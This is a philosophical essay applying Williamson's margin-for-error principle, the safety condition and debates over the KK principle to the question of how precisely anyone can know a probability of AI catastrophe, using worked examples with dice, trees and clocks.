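# Margins for error and how precisely a probability of catastrophe can be known

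## What it means to know a probability

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that an observer with limited powers can know a quantity only to within a margin for error. Someone looking at a distant tree may know that it is between 40 and 60 feet tall, but not that it is exactly 52 feet tall. People now argue in public about the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster. Because probabilities are quantities too, Williamson's argument bears on whether anyone could know that probability, and how precisely.

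Suppose a speaker says, "the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 20 percent." *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026), a news explainer, lists similar estimates from Elon Musk (around 20 percent), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic (10 to 25 percent), and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks (10 to 20 percent). Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Even a wild guess can be correct, so what more would the speaker need for the statement to be knowledge?

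A probability of AI "doom" first needs a clear statement of what "doom" means. Scribner notes that some people use the word to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a remedy for this vagueness from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure and give it a deadline. Suppose the speaker means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, caused by AI, before 2100. This defines the event that the 20 percent refers to, but leaves open what kind of probability it is.

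### Three things the number may describe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three main concepts of probability: physical probability, the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and a person's degree of confidence. Because ordinary English uses "chance" for all three, it helps to have a separate word for each, and an example of each in which the probability is 20 percent.

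A *chance* is an objective probability that depends only on how the world works. A well-made ten-sided die with two red faces would have a 20 percent chance of landing on red even if nobody had ever thought about it. The encyclopedia's example is a radium atom, whose probability of decaying within a year is roughly 0.0004 whatever anyone believes about radium.

An *evidential probability* is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of how confident anyone actually is. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 20 have a certain disease. A test comes back positive for 18 of those 20, and also for 72 of the 980 healthy people. That makes 90 positive results, 18 of them correct, so for a patient who knows these figures, has a positive result, and knows nothing else relevant, the evidential probability of having the disease is 18/90, or 20 percent. This probability doesn't require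 any randomness in the patient's body, where the disease is already either present or absent. A second test could move the number to 3 percent or to 70 percent without any change in the patient's health, because it would change the evidence.

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives this idea an exact form. Start with a prior distribution, which assigns a weight to every possibility before any evidence comes in. Then take the probability of the claim conditional on everything the person knows. In symbols, for a claim *p* and total knowledge *E*, the evidential probability is

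P(*p* given *E*) = P(*p* and *E*) / P(*E*).

With the patient's figures this is 0.018/0.090 = 0.20.

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A man looks out of the window before a walk and has a hunch that it will probably stay dry. If he would pay at most 20 pence for a ticket that pays one pound if it rains, his credence in rain is about 0.2. That is his credence even if he has checked no forecast and his hunch is a poor response to the sky in front of him.

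These three can differ for the same event. Suppose a crate holds 36 weighted dice with different chances of landing on red. Six dice have a 20 percent chance, five each have 19 and 21 percent, four each have 18 and 22, three each have 17 and 23, two each have 16 and 24, and one each has 15 and 25. A woman who knows these figures picks a die blindly and gets one with a 23 percent chance of red. Her evidence supports red on the next roll to degree 0.20, the average over the crate, because she can't tell which die she has. She feels lucky, so her credence in red is 0.35. If she says "the probability of red is 20 percent", her statement is true of her evidence but false of both the die and her credence.

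If the speaker means a chance, they are claiming that the world has a definite tendency to end up in catastrophe before 2100, comparable to the die's tendency to land on red. If the world has no such tendency, there is no such chance to know. If the speaker means an evidential probability, they are claiming that everything they know about AI, taken together, supports the prediction to that degree. If they mean a credence, they are reporting how confident they are. These readings differ in whether the speaker contradicts somebody else who says 60 percent. If both people are talking about the chance, they contradict each other. If each is talking about their own evidence, they may both be right, because they may know different things. If they are only reporting credences, they don't contradict each other, just as two people who report different heights for themselves don't.

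A person can accept more than one of these concepts. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, a standard work on how credence and chance fit together, starts from reasonable credence and says that those who do so need not oppose other conceptions. But a speaker has to mean one of them at a time, and in public debate it is often unclear which. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports one such exchange. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he hadn't been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing of a 10 percent possibility that it would crash.

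Huang's complaint about the basis for Hinton's figure is fair to raise if the figure is a chance or an evidential probability. It doesn't apply if the figure is a credence, because Hinton can be exactly as confident as he says with no science behind him. But the bus comparison seems to need more than a credence. One man's bad feeling gives other passengers little reason to stay off the bus unless they think the feeling is a response to something about the bus.

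### Truth, and why truth is not enough

People can only know what is true. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however sure they are, because it isn't. So if the speaker knows that the probability is 20 percent, it is 20 percent.

Someone can know the risk of an event without knowing whether it will happen. This can sound odd because, as *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out, to speak of a risk of explosion is to say that one doesn't know whether there will be an explosion, so knowledge about risk is "knowledge about the unknown." In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of a book by the philosopher Sarah Moss, Easwaran (2018) gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant, who can know that it is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left. Knowing that it is probably to the left is enough to make turning right a mistake.

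Easwaran also asks what could make it *true* that the restaurant is "probably" to the left, when it is in fact on one side or the other. In Moss's answer, the thing known is not an ordinary proposition. The three readings supply a more conventional answer, that a probability statement is true if the relevant quantity (the chance, the degree of support or the credence) has the stated value. So the outcome by itself doesn't show whether the speaker was right. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that doesn't refute the claim that the chance was 20 percent, just as a die landing on white doesn't refute the claim that two of its faces are red.

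Truth isn't enough for knowledge, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock to introduce the safety condition, the condition that matters most here. A woman glances at a clock that reads noon and believes, correctly, that it is noon. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a good reason for her belief, since clocks are usually right, yet she doesn't know the time. If she had looked a few minutes later, she would have formed the same belief in the same way and been wrong.

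Her belief fails to meet a condition called *safety*, which says that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts an easy possibility, that its author's unreliable old car breaks down, with a remote one, that the author wins the 100 metres at the next Olympics, which would take an incredible run of events. Only easy possibilities threaten knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how strict the condition should be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson allows no false belief in any close case, while Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few in cases that are close but not very close. Williamson also warns against treating safety as a recipe, because we judge which cases are close partly by judging whether the person knows. Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe at all. Still,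 the condition explains the clock case, and the argument about the tree relies on it.

In the examples just given, the easy possibility was also the likely one, but safety differs from a low probability of error, as Williamson (2009) insists in *Probability and Danger*. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million believes, before hearing the result, that the ticket has lost. The belief has a probability of 0.999999, but it could easily have been false, because a different ball could have come up in the same draw. Many philosophers conclude that the ticket holder doesn't know the ticket has lost. So a speaker who is 95 percent sure that the probability of catastrophe lies in some range has not shown that they know it does.

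Beliefs in exact numbers are especially prone to this kind of failure. Somebody might look at the same tree, believe that it is 624 inches tall to the nearest inch, and happen to be right. Human eyesight doesn't register a difference of one inch in a tree that tall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Williamson's diagnosis that, if the tree had been one inch taller, the same look would have produced the same belief, which would have been false.

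The crate gives the same result for a probability. Suppose this time the woman picks a die whose chance of red is exactly 20 percent, and she believes it is exactly 20 percent. Her belief is true. It is also the best guess available, since six of the 36 dice have that chance and no other value has more than five. But she could easily have picked another die, and she would have believed the same thing about that one. Even better odds might not be enough for knowledge. If 35 of the 36 dice had a chance of exactly 20 percent, her guess would almost certainly be right, but she could still have picked the remaining die as easily as any other.

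She can know the exact evidential probability of red on her next roll, which is 20 percent, but only because the example includes an inventory with exact figures from which she can work it out. The speaker has no such list and has to judge how strongly a large and untidy body of evidence points toward catastrophe. If that evidence had supported the prediction to degree 0.21 or 0.18, the speaker would probably still have said 20 percent. Even a credence may be hard to pin down this finely, since it is far from clear that a person can tell a confidence of 0.20 from one of 0.21 by introspection.

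### Points and ranges

A *point estimate* is an exact number, such as 20 percent. A *coarse estimate* is a claim that a probability lies in a range, such as 10 to 30 percent, or is above or below some bound. Many estimates of AI risk are already coarse. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is a range. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a lower bound when he wrote that he thought the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent. Harford, who quotes him, also reports an upper bound from a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. It puts the probability of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent.

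"Roughly 20 percent" is also coarse, but its limits are unstated, and people may mean different things by "roughly". For now, it will mean the range from 10 to 30 percent.

That range follows logically from any point inside it. If the probability is exactly 20 percent, then it is between 10 and 30 percent. The range doesn't imply any particular point, so it is the weaker claim. If the true value is 21 percent, for example, "exactly 20 percent" is false but the range is still correct. The inference from point to range is guaranteed only if the event, the deadline and the kind of probability stay the same. Hubinger's claim does imply that the probability of AI killing all humans *this century* is above 10 percent, because whatever happens within the decade also happens within the century. But a probability of 20 percent for the century doesn't imply that the probability for the decade is above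 10 percent.

Weaker claims are easier to know. Someone who knows the exact probability can also know a range that they deduce from it, and a range may be knowable even when the exact probability isn't, because there are fewer ways for it to be false. The woman with the die can know that its chance of red is between 15 and 25 percent, since that is true of every die in the crate. But a range gives her less information than an exact figure would, and the range from 0 to 100 percent, which anyone can know, gives none.

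A range can also be too narrow. Suppose she says 18 to 22 percent. Twenty-four of the 36 dice fall within that range, so she has two chances in three of being right. But she could easily have picked one of the other twelve, so even if she is right, she doesn't know that the probability is in that range.

We can tell from the crate's inventory how wide the range has to be, but nobody has an inventory of the ways this century could go, or of the verdicts a careful person could easily have reached about it. So two questions remain open about the speaker's 20 percent. When can someone know that a probability lies within a range, but not its exact value? And when is even a range too narrow for them to know that the probability lies within it?

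## Why a limited observer can know a range but not a point

Williamson answers both questions by starting from the limits of eyesight. He made the argument in the article "Inexact Knowledge" (1992) and again in the book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), where the observer is Mr Magoo, named after a short-sighted cartoon character. Magoo looks at a distant tree and can see that it is neither 10 nor 10,000 inches tall, but he can't judge its height to the nearest inch.

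### From safety to a margin

The argument combines the safety condition with the fact that Magoo can't tell a tree of one height from one an inch taller. He could easily have made the same judgment about either tree. This affects more than beliefs in an exact height. Suppose the tree is 624 inches tall and Magoo judges only that it isn't 623 inches tall. He is right, but he could easily have made the same judgment about a 623-inch tree, and then he would have been wrong. So he doesn't know that the tree isn't 623 inches tall.

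The same reasoning works at any height and in both directions, and it gives the *margin for error principle*: if the tree is *i* inches tall, Magoo doesn't know that it isn't *i* + 1 inches tall, or that it isn't *i* − 1. Magoo therefore can't know the tree's exact height, because if he knew that it was 624 inches tall, he could deduce that it wasn't 623.

One inch is far less than anyone's real margin for a tree that size. Suppose Magoo could easily have made the same judgments about a tree up to 8 feet taller or shorter. Then he can know only what is true of every height in that span. If the tree is 52 feet tall, the span runs from 44 to 60 feet, so he can know that the tree is between 40 and 60 feet tall. With a margin of 10 feet he couldn't know this, because the span would reach 62 feet.

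Many small failures to tell heights apart don't add up to total ignorance. Williamson illustrates this in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* with a long line of people some distance away, arranged from tallest to shortest. You can't see any difference in height between neighbours, but you can easily see that the first person is taller than the last.

Some critics deny that the principle follows from safety. If Magoo happened to stop judging "it isn't 623 inches" at exactly the height where that judgment becomes false, he would never make it falsely, and the judgment would be safe right up to that height. Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the principle against objections of this kind. It seems that a man with Magoo's eyesight could have such precise habits of judgment only by luck. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects instead that the argument fails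 where the quantity could not easily have had another value.

The derivation doesn't depend on how often Magoo gets heights wrong, so a margin for error differs from a statistician's confidence interval, which is tied to how often a method misses. The belief that a lottery ticket has lost is very probable but not safe, and a belief can also be safe but improbable. Suppose a woman believes 5,000 things, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being false. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, which is less than 1 percent. Yet if none of the beliefs is false in any nearby case, the belief that they are all true isn't false in any nearby case either, and she can come to know it by putting together what she knows. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people know objectively improbable truths. A reader may count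 this against the safety condition, but anyone who accepts the condition can't work out a margin for error from an error rate alone.

### The unmarked clock

The tree example is hard to make exact, because Magoo is probably better at judging short trees than tall ones. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson replaces the tree with an unmarked clock face that has one hand. The hand can point to any of *n* evenly spaced positions, and neighbouring positions are too close together for the observer to tell apart. The observer can judge the hand's position equally well anywhere on the face.

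Let the margin be *h* steps. A position is *epistemically possible* if it is compatible with everything the observer knows, which here means any position within *h* steps of the true one. The strongest claim the observer knows therefore covers 2*h* + 1 positions, made up of the true one and *h* on each side. If *h* steps make up five minutes and the hand is at four o'clock, the observer knows that it points somewhere between 3:55 and 4:05, and nothing stronger.

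The observer can know that particular claim only when the hand is exactly at four. If the hand were one step further clockwise, the epistemically possible positions would also shift one step, and one of them would lie beyond 4:05. This is also why, on the observer's own evidence, the probability that they know the claim is only 1 in 2*h* + 1. A stricter standard for knowledge would make *h* larger but leave the pattern the same, unless the margin covered the whole dial and the observer learned nothing by looking.

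### Repeating "knows" on a percentage scale

A percentage scale can replace the dial. Suppose our speaker can judge the probability of catastrophe with a margin of 5 points, wherever the true value lies. The 5-point figure is invented to make the arithmetic easy.

The speaker claims that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent. To know this, they need the claim to be true at every value within 5 points of the actual probability. If the actual probability is 17 percent, then for all the speaker knows it could be anywhere from 12 to 22 percent. Those values are all within the claimed range, so the speaker knows the claim. If the actual probability is 13 percent, then for all the speaker knows it could be 8 percent, which is outside the range, so they don't know the claim. In general, they know it if the actual probability is between 15 and 25 percent.

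If the actual value is 17 percent, the speaker knows the claim but doesn't know that they know it. For all they know, the value is 13, and at 13 they wouldn't know the claim. To know that they know, they need every value within 5 points of the actual one to lie between 15 and 25, which happens only at exactly 20. They never have a third level of knowledge, because even at 20 the value could be 21 for all they know, and at 21 they wouldn't know that they know. The same steps give the results for other claims centred on 20.

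| The speaker's claim | They know it if the true value is | They know that they know it if the value is | They have a third level if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 22 percent | no value | no value | no value |
| 15 to 25 percent | exactly 20 | no value | no value |
| 10 to 30 percent | 15 to 25 | exactly 20 | no value |
| 5 to 35 percent | 10 to 30 | 15 to 25 | exactly 20 |

Each extra "knows" takes one more margin, *d*, off both ends of the range. For *k* levels of knowledge, the true value must therefore be at least *k* times *d* from both ends. At the centre of a range of half-width *c*, the number of levels is *c*/*d*, rounded down. The range from 10 to 30 has a half-width of 10, which gives two levels with a margin of 5, three with a margin of 3, and none with a margin of 12. Away from the centre, the same calculation uses the distance to the nearer end instead of *c*.

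For a claim with one bound, such as "at least 10 percent", only the distance to that bound matters. If the true value is 60 percent and the margin is 5 percentage points, the speaker has ten levels of knowledge that the probability is at least 10 percent. If the true value is 12 percent, the claim is still true, but the speaker doesn't know it.

### Why this defeats the KK principle

The *KK principle* is that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. The speaker is a counterexample when the true value is 17 percent. They know that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent, but they could not find out that they know this by thinking harder, because they cannot judge the probability precisely enough.

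Williamson also has an argument that assumes KK and derives a contradiction, so the case against KK doesn't rest only on the table, which a defender might say simply builds in the result. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, lays it out for a tree that is 100 inches tall, with a margin of one inch. Magoo knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He also knows his own margin, so he knows that if he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall, then it isn't 1 inch tall. He deduces, and so comes to know, that it isn't 1 inch tall. By KK he knows that he knows *this*, and the same reasoning shows that the tree isn't 2 inches tall. After a hundred rounds Magoo knows that the tree isn't 100 inches tall, which is impossible because the tree is 100 inches tall and nobody can know something false.

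The chain resembles the ancient puzzle about taking grains from a heap one at a time, but that puzzle depends on the vagueness of the word "heap", while Williamson's argument doesn't depend on vagueness in the word "knows". As Dutant explains, the argument works even if we give "knows" a perfectly precise meaning, because each step rests on Magoo's eyesight. Magoo also doesn't have to know the exact size of his margin. He only needs to know that it is at least a tenth of an inch, although the chain then has more links.

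Williamson rejects KK and keeps the other premises. Dutant describes the drawbacks of this position, under which no amount of reasoning can give an observer unlimited levels of knowledge about anything they know inexactly. Even Magoo's knowledge that the tree is more than a thousandth of an inch tall has a limited number of levels, 99 if his margin is one inch. Most people would have thought that there was no limit in such an easy case.

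### A margin around the estimate

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends KK with a different account of knowledge. Very roughly, he treats knowledge as the information that a person's state carries about the world when conditions are normal. For example, a fuel gauge might never be off by more than 5 litres when it works normally. If it reads 20, a driver who trusts it can know that the tank holds between 15 and 25 litres, even if the tank holds 25. The driver's knowledge depends on the reading, which is the same in every case compatible with what the driver knows. The driver therefore has the same knowledge in all those cases, and so can know that they have it.

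Dutant applies a similar idea to Magoo, building on a model by Joseph Halpern. Suppose Magoo's estimates are never off by more than an inch, and he estimates that a 100-inch tree is 99 inches tall. By Williamson's principle he can't know that the tree isn't 101 inches tall, because its actual height is only an inch less. Dutant replies that Magoo would never have estimated 99 inches for a 101-inch tree, so his estimate lets him rule out that height. The margin then surrounds the estimate instead of the true height, and the chain of deductions can't start.

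The KK principle, that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, holds in Halpern's model only because Magoo never mistakes his own estimate. Dutant points out that if Magoo can confuse an estimate of 99 with one of 100, he may know something about the tree without knowing that he knows it. People may misread their own confidence in the same way when they judge risks.

Williamson has a model that tracks both the real and the apparent position of the clock's hand. The observer knows the apparent position exactly, but knows the real position only to within a range, which is centred on the apparent position and extends on each side by the margin plus the size of the error in the appearance. On the percentage scale, with a margin of 5, an apparent value of 20 and a true value of 23, the speaker knows only that the true value is between 12 and 28. On the gauge view, they would know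 that it is between 15 and 25. KK still fails in Williamson's model, because the range widens as the true value moves away from the apparent one.

The disagreement is about whether a poor estimate reduces what the observer knows even when its error is within the usual limits. The gauge view is most plausible for an instrument with a sharp maximum error, because the range then always includes the true value, even if only at its edge. Human judgments of large, untidy questions don't seem to have a sharp maximum error. Someone who could be off by 5 points could usually also be off by 5.1, so if the true value is right at the edge of their range, they were lucky that the range included it. Williamson's model seems better for judgments like these. On either view, the observer knows a range and not a point, because several true values are compatible with the same estimate.

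### Using the margin only once

Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, accepts that Magoo has a margin but argues that he can't apply it repeatedly. In Cohen's story, Aya and Bob teach the same class. Aya writes to the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who can't reach Aya, writes that there will be a quiz that week, and that if the students know from Aya's message that there is no quiz on a given day, there won't be one the next day either. One student reasons that no quiz on Monday means none on Tuesday, therefore none on Wednesday, and so on through the week, and concludes that the teachers have contradicted each other. Another student sees that Bob's message applies only once. It lets the students exclude Tuesday, because they know about Monday from Aya, but their knowledge about Tuesday doesn't come from Aya alone, so they can't exclude Wednesday, which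 is when the quiz takes place.

Cohen thinks Magoo is in the same position. His margin for error applies to what he can learn by looking. When he deduces that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, he relies partly on his knowledge of his own eyesight, so that margin no longer applies to his conclusion. He can rule out one extra inch this way but can't repeat the step, so no contradiction follows, even if KK is true.

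*Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* develops this objection in formal logic and gives an example that shows why the source of knowledge matters. Ann looks at a clock that shows 12:17, with a margin for error of one minute. An oracle then tells her, truthfully, that the time isn't between 12:00 and 12:16. She now knows that it isn't 12:16, although the hand is only a minute away from there. So the one-minute margin can't apply to everything Ann knows about the clock, regardless of source. In the paper's own model, Ann always knows what she knows, but before she looks, she can't know how much she will learn.

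Williamson's supporters can reply that safety applies to all knowledge, including what Magoo works out by deduction, so every new conclusion needs a margin of its own. Cohen grants this but denies that the margin has to be the same each time. For eyesight, similar cases are those in which the hand is in nearly the same place, but similar cases are much harder to identify when knowledge comes from a mixture of looking, testimony and inference. Cohen allows that somebody might rebuild the argument with a new margin at every step, but doubts that the result would be as simple or as appealing.

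This seems a good objection to the deduction about Magoo, but it doesn't affect the claim that a single look yields only a range. In the table, it leaves the column for plain knowledge unchanged and removes the reason for accepting the two columns to its right. It also makes it harder to give the speaker a margin. Someone who judges the risk from AI draws on testimony, arguments and a few observations, and there is no reason to expect one fixed number of points to cover them all.

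### Knowing how inexact one's knowledge is

With a fixed margin for error, the only position an observer can know that they can't exclude is the true one. This is odd, because an ordinary observer can surely know the modest fact that there are several particular positions they can't exclude. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, take a clock with 60 positions, a hand at position 20 and a margin of 5. The observer can't exclude 19, but they can't know this, because for all they know the hand is at 25, and if it were, they could rule out 19. The same reasoning, with the hand at 15, applies to every position beyond 20.

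In the same way, a speaker whose true value is 20 percent could not know that they are unable to exclude 19 percent, which is hard to believe. The model assumes that the observer knows the margin exactly. Williamson concedes that this is a simplification and that real observers usually don't know their margins. But Dutant and Rosenkranz show that dropping the assumption can make the problem worse. If the observer doesn't know that their margin is as large as it is, then for all they know they can exclude even the true position.

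Their remedy is to let the range widen as the hand moves away from some best-placed position. Suppose this position is 20, where the observer would know the hand is between 15 and 25. If the hand were at 22, they would know only that it was between 13 and 27, and at 25 only that it was between 10 and 30. All these ranges include 19, so the observer can know that 19 is still open. This version uses the same rule as Williamson's clock with appearances, with the best-placed position replacing the apparent one.

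KK still fails under the remedy. If the best-placed value on the percentage scale is 20, every entry in the table stays the same. Williamson has also tried to show that the failure of KK doesn't depend on the details of any one model. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* he lets the possible cases differ in any number of other ways, such as the observer's biases and the size of the margin. He mainly requires that the whole set of cases keep the same structure when rotated, so that no position on the dial is special. For example, an observer may be better at judging hands near six o'clock, as long as the set also includes a matching case in which the observer is better near nine.

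### Margins that shrink

In *Iterated Knowledge*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives two reasons for wanting more than one or two levels of knowledge. The first comes from ordinary speech. It is strange to say "it's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining", and just as strange with more "knows" added. He proposes that people may assert only what they know at every level. The second reason concerns permission. If you may drive home only when sober, then it seems that you may drive only when you know you are sober, since otherwise it would be too risky. By the same reasoning, you must also know that you know you are sober, and so on without end. If nobody ever had unlimited levels of knowledge about ordinary matters, much normal talk and behaviour would be improper.

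Goldstein looks for ways to allow unlimited levels of knowledge without accepting KK. One is to weaken the margin principle so that it requires only some margin at each height, however small, instead of one margin that applies at every height. In his example, a tree looks 100 feet tall and is 100 feet tall. The observer knows that it is at least 90 feet tall, knows that they know that it is at least 85, and has a third level of knowledge that it is at least 82.5. Each further level lowers the bound by half as much as the one before it, so the total reduction never reaches 20 feet, and the observer knows at every level that the tree is more than 80 feet tall.

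The same pattern fits the percentage scale. Suppose the true value is 20 percent, and the margin at any value above 10 is half the distance down to 10. At 20 percent the margin is 5 points, so the speaker knows that the value is at least 15. At 15 the margin is 2.5 points, so they know that they know that it is at least 12.5. At the third level the lower bound is 11.25. The bound stays above 10 at every level, so they have every level of knowledge that the probability is above 10 percent. KK can still fail, because they know that the value is at least 15 without knowing that they know it.

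This account requires extremely fine discrimination close to the bound. If the true value were 10.1 percent, this speaker's margin would be a twentieth of a percentage point, so they could rule out a value of exactly 10 percent. Similarly, if Goldstein's tree looked 100 feet tall but were really 80.1, the observer could still rule out 80. It is hard to see how someone who had misjudged a tree by nearly 20 feet could do that, and harder still to see how someone judging the risk of catastrophe could.

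His other proposals are different compromises. One says that anyone who knows that they know something knows it at every level, although they may know it without knowing that they know it. Another says that anyone who knows something can never rule out that they know it at every level. Both require exceptions to the margin principle. Fiat (2025), in *Knowing to infinity*, argues that none of this weakening is necessary. People can know some things at every level and others only up to some level, and Fiat shows that both are consistent with the margin for error principle.

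It may also be a mistake to put so much weight on the number of levels. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* constructs cases in which someone goes from one level of knowledge to any number of levels without their knowledge improving in any way. If that is right, a speaker who knows that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent, but doesn't know that they know it, need not be worse placed to act on it than someone who knows it at every level.

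## Margins when the probability itself could not easily have differed

Williamson's argument about Magoo depends on the limits of Magoo's eyesight and also on the fact that a tree 624 inches tall could easily have been an inch shorter, for instance after a dry summer. But some quantities could not easily have had a slightly different value, and some probabilities may be among them. Suppose a speaker correctly guesses that the probability of catastrophe is exactly 20 percent. If the probability could not easily have been 19 or 21 percent, the speaker's belief seemingly could not easily have been false, even though it was a guess.

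### A quantity that stays put

Mahtani turns this into a general objection to Williamson's claim that margin for error principles govern all inexact knowledge. According to Mahtani, Williamson's argument for these principles fails wherever the quantity has the same value in every close case.

Suppose the only factory selling flagpoles in an area makes them all 624 inches long and scraps any that come out even slightly longer or shorter. Magoo, who has never heard of the factory, looks at one of its poles from a distance and judges that it isn't 623 inches tall. To show that he doesn't know this, Williamson needs a close case in which Magoo makes the same judgment about a 623-inch pole, and there isn't one. Yet Magoo sees the pole no better than he saw the tree. It would be strange if the strictness of a factory he has never heard of let him know the pole's height to the inch.

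The objection shows that Magoo's ignorance of the exact height must have some source other than the heights the pole could easily have had. Mahtani considers two replies, rejects both, and concludes that Williamson's account of inexact knowledge is not compelling.

It doesn't help to give up the margin principle and rely on the safety condition alone. Beddor and Goldstein, in *Mighty Knowledge*, formulate the margin principle as requiring that what a person knows is true in every nearby case. Safety, they explain, is weaker because it requires this only of the nearby cases in which the person believes it. A belief that the pole is exactly 624 inches tall meets both conditions, because the pole has that height in every nearby case.

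Some chances resemble the flagpole. A radium atom's probability of decaying within a year presumably depends on the laws of physics, which could not easily have been different. The woman with the crate, by contrast, could easily have picked a die with a different chance of red. If there is a chance of AI catastrophe this century, it seems more like the die's, since it presumably depends on political and engineering decisions that could easily have gone another way.

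Evidential probability is the harder case. On the logical view of probability, which John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap developed, the support that evidence E gives to a claim H depends only on the contents of E and H. The degree of support is therefore a matter of necessity, as is whether one statement follows from another. If we assume a single correct prior distribution, the figures for the patient with the positive test support the diagnosis to degree 18/90, or 0.2, and could not have supported it to degree 0.21. The patient could easily have had other evidence, such as a second test result, but the question would then have been about a different E.

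On this view, the belief that E supports H to degree exactly 0.2 is either true or false in every possible case. If it is true, nobody could have held it falsely, so it meets the safety condition no matter how the believer came by it. The same is true in arithmetic. Suppose a student who can't do division has to write 18/90 as a decimal, and puts down 0.2 because 2 is her lucky number. Her answer is right and could not have been wrong, but she doesn't know it. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, points out that all true mathematical beliefs pass the usual safety test trivially in this way. Nobody thinks this is a problem for mathematical knowledge, because safety is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Some other condition therefore has to explain why the student doesn't know.

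### Letting the judgment vary instead

The student could easily have had a different lucky number and written 0.7, when the right answer would still have been 0.2. Her actual belief could not have been false, but the same method could easily have given her a false one. This suggests that when we test whether a belief is safe, we should count every false answer the person could easily have reached by the same method, not only cases in which the belief they actually hold is false.

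*Variation in the fact* is the range of values the quantity could easily have had. *Variation in the judgment* is the range of answers the same method could easily have given with the quantity unchanged. Magoo's tree is an example of the first, since its height could easily have been different while the judgment stayed the same. The student's case is an example of the second, because the student could easily have given a different answer even though the value of 18/90 is fixed.

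The repair tells us how wide a coarse estimate has to be. Let *v* be the true value, which is the same in all nearby cases, and let *o* be the method's output, meaning the number the person arrives at. The person claims only that the true value lies within *c* points of that output. This claim is true if the distance between *o* and *v* is no more than *c*. For the belief to be safe, the claim must come out true for every output the method could easily have given, so

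*c* ≥ the largest |*o* − *v*| among the nearby outputs.

Suppose *v* is 20 percent and our speaker, weighing the same evidence on another day, could easily have arrived at anything from 14 to 27 percent. The output furthest from the true value is 27, which is 7 points away, so *c* must be at least 7. With *c* at 7, an output of 27 gives the range from 20 to 34, which includes 20. With *c* at 6, it gives the range from 21 to 33, which doesn't. So even if the speaker's actual output is exactly 20, they don't know that the value is between 14 and 26 percent, because they could easily have said 27 and claimed something false. "Roughly 20 percent", in the sense of 10 to 30, passes the test because its *c* is 10, which is above 7.

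If the true value is still 20 percent but the speaker's method could easily have given anything from 40 to 45, these outputs span only 5 points, compared with 13 before. But the furthest of them is 25 points from the true value, so *c* must be at least 25, and an output of 42 then supports only the claim that the value is between 17 and 67 percent. A method that gives nearly the same answer every time is stable but may be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads 20 kilos too high.

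The spread of the outputs sets a minimum for *c*. If the outputs run from 14 to 27, the true value has to be within *c* of both, so *c* must be at least half the spread, or 6.5 points, wherever the true value lies. A speaker can therefore learn from the variation in their answers that their range is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough. For that they would need to know how far their answers are from the true value, which is what they are trying to find out.

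A biased method can still support a one-sided bound. If the true value is 20 percent and every nearby output lies between 40 and 45 percent, it is true each time that the value is no higher than the output. A speaker who says "at most 42 percent" therefore has a safe belief, although nobody could tell from the outputs alone that the method errs upward.

A single condition covers both kinds of variation: *c* must be at least as large as the greatest distance between the output and the true value within any one nearby case. If the output and the true value change together, *c* can be small even when each of them varies a lot. For example, a thermometer may be accurate to within half a degree even if the room's temperature could easily have been anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees.

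### What counts as the same method

All of this depends on what counts as an output the same method could easily have given. If you know something because you saw it, it doesn't matter that somebody might have lied to you about it instead, so the condition has to mention methods. The philosopher John Hawthorne makes this point in a survey of safety theories that 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* summarizes.

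But any act of judging can be described more or less broadly, and the choice of description changes *c*. Here are made-up figures for a speaker who says 20 percent when the true value is 20 percent.

| Description of the method | Outputs it could easily have given | Smallest safe *c* | What an output of 20 lets the speaker claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exact train of thought, step for step | 20 only | 0 | exactly 20 percent |
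| This speaker weighing this evidence | 14 to 27 | 7 | 13 to 27 percent |
| Any informed person weighing this evidence | 5 to 60 | 40 | 0 to 60 percent |
| Any way of coming up with a number | 0 to 100 | 80 | 0 to 100 percent |

If we describe the method as narrowly as possible, every correct guess passes, even the student's if her method is "write a 2 after the decimal point". But if the description is as broad as possible, nobody can know anything informative about a probability, because careless people's wild answers count against careful people's answers.

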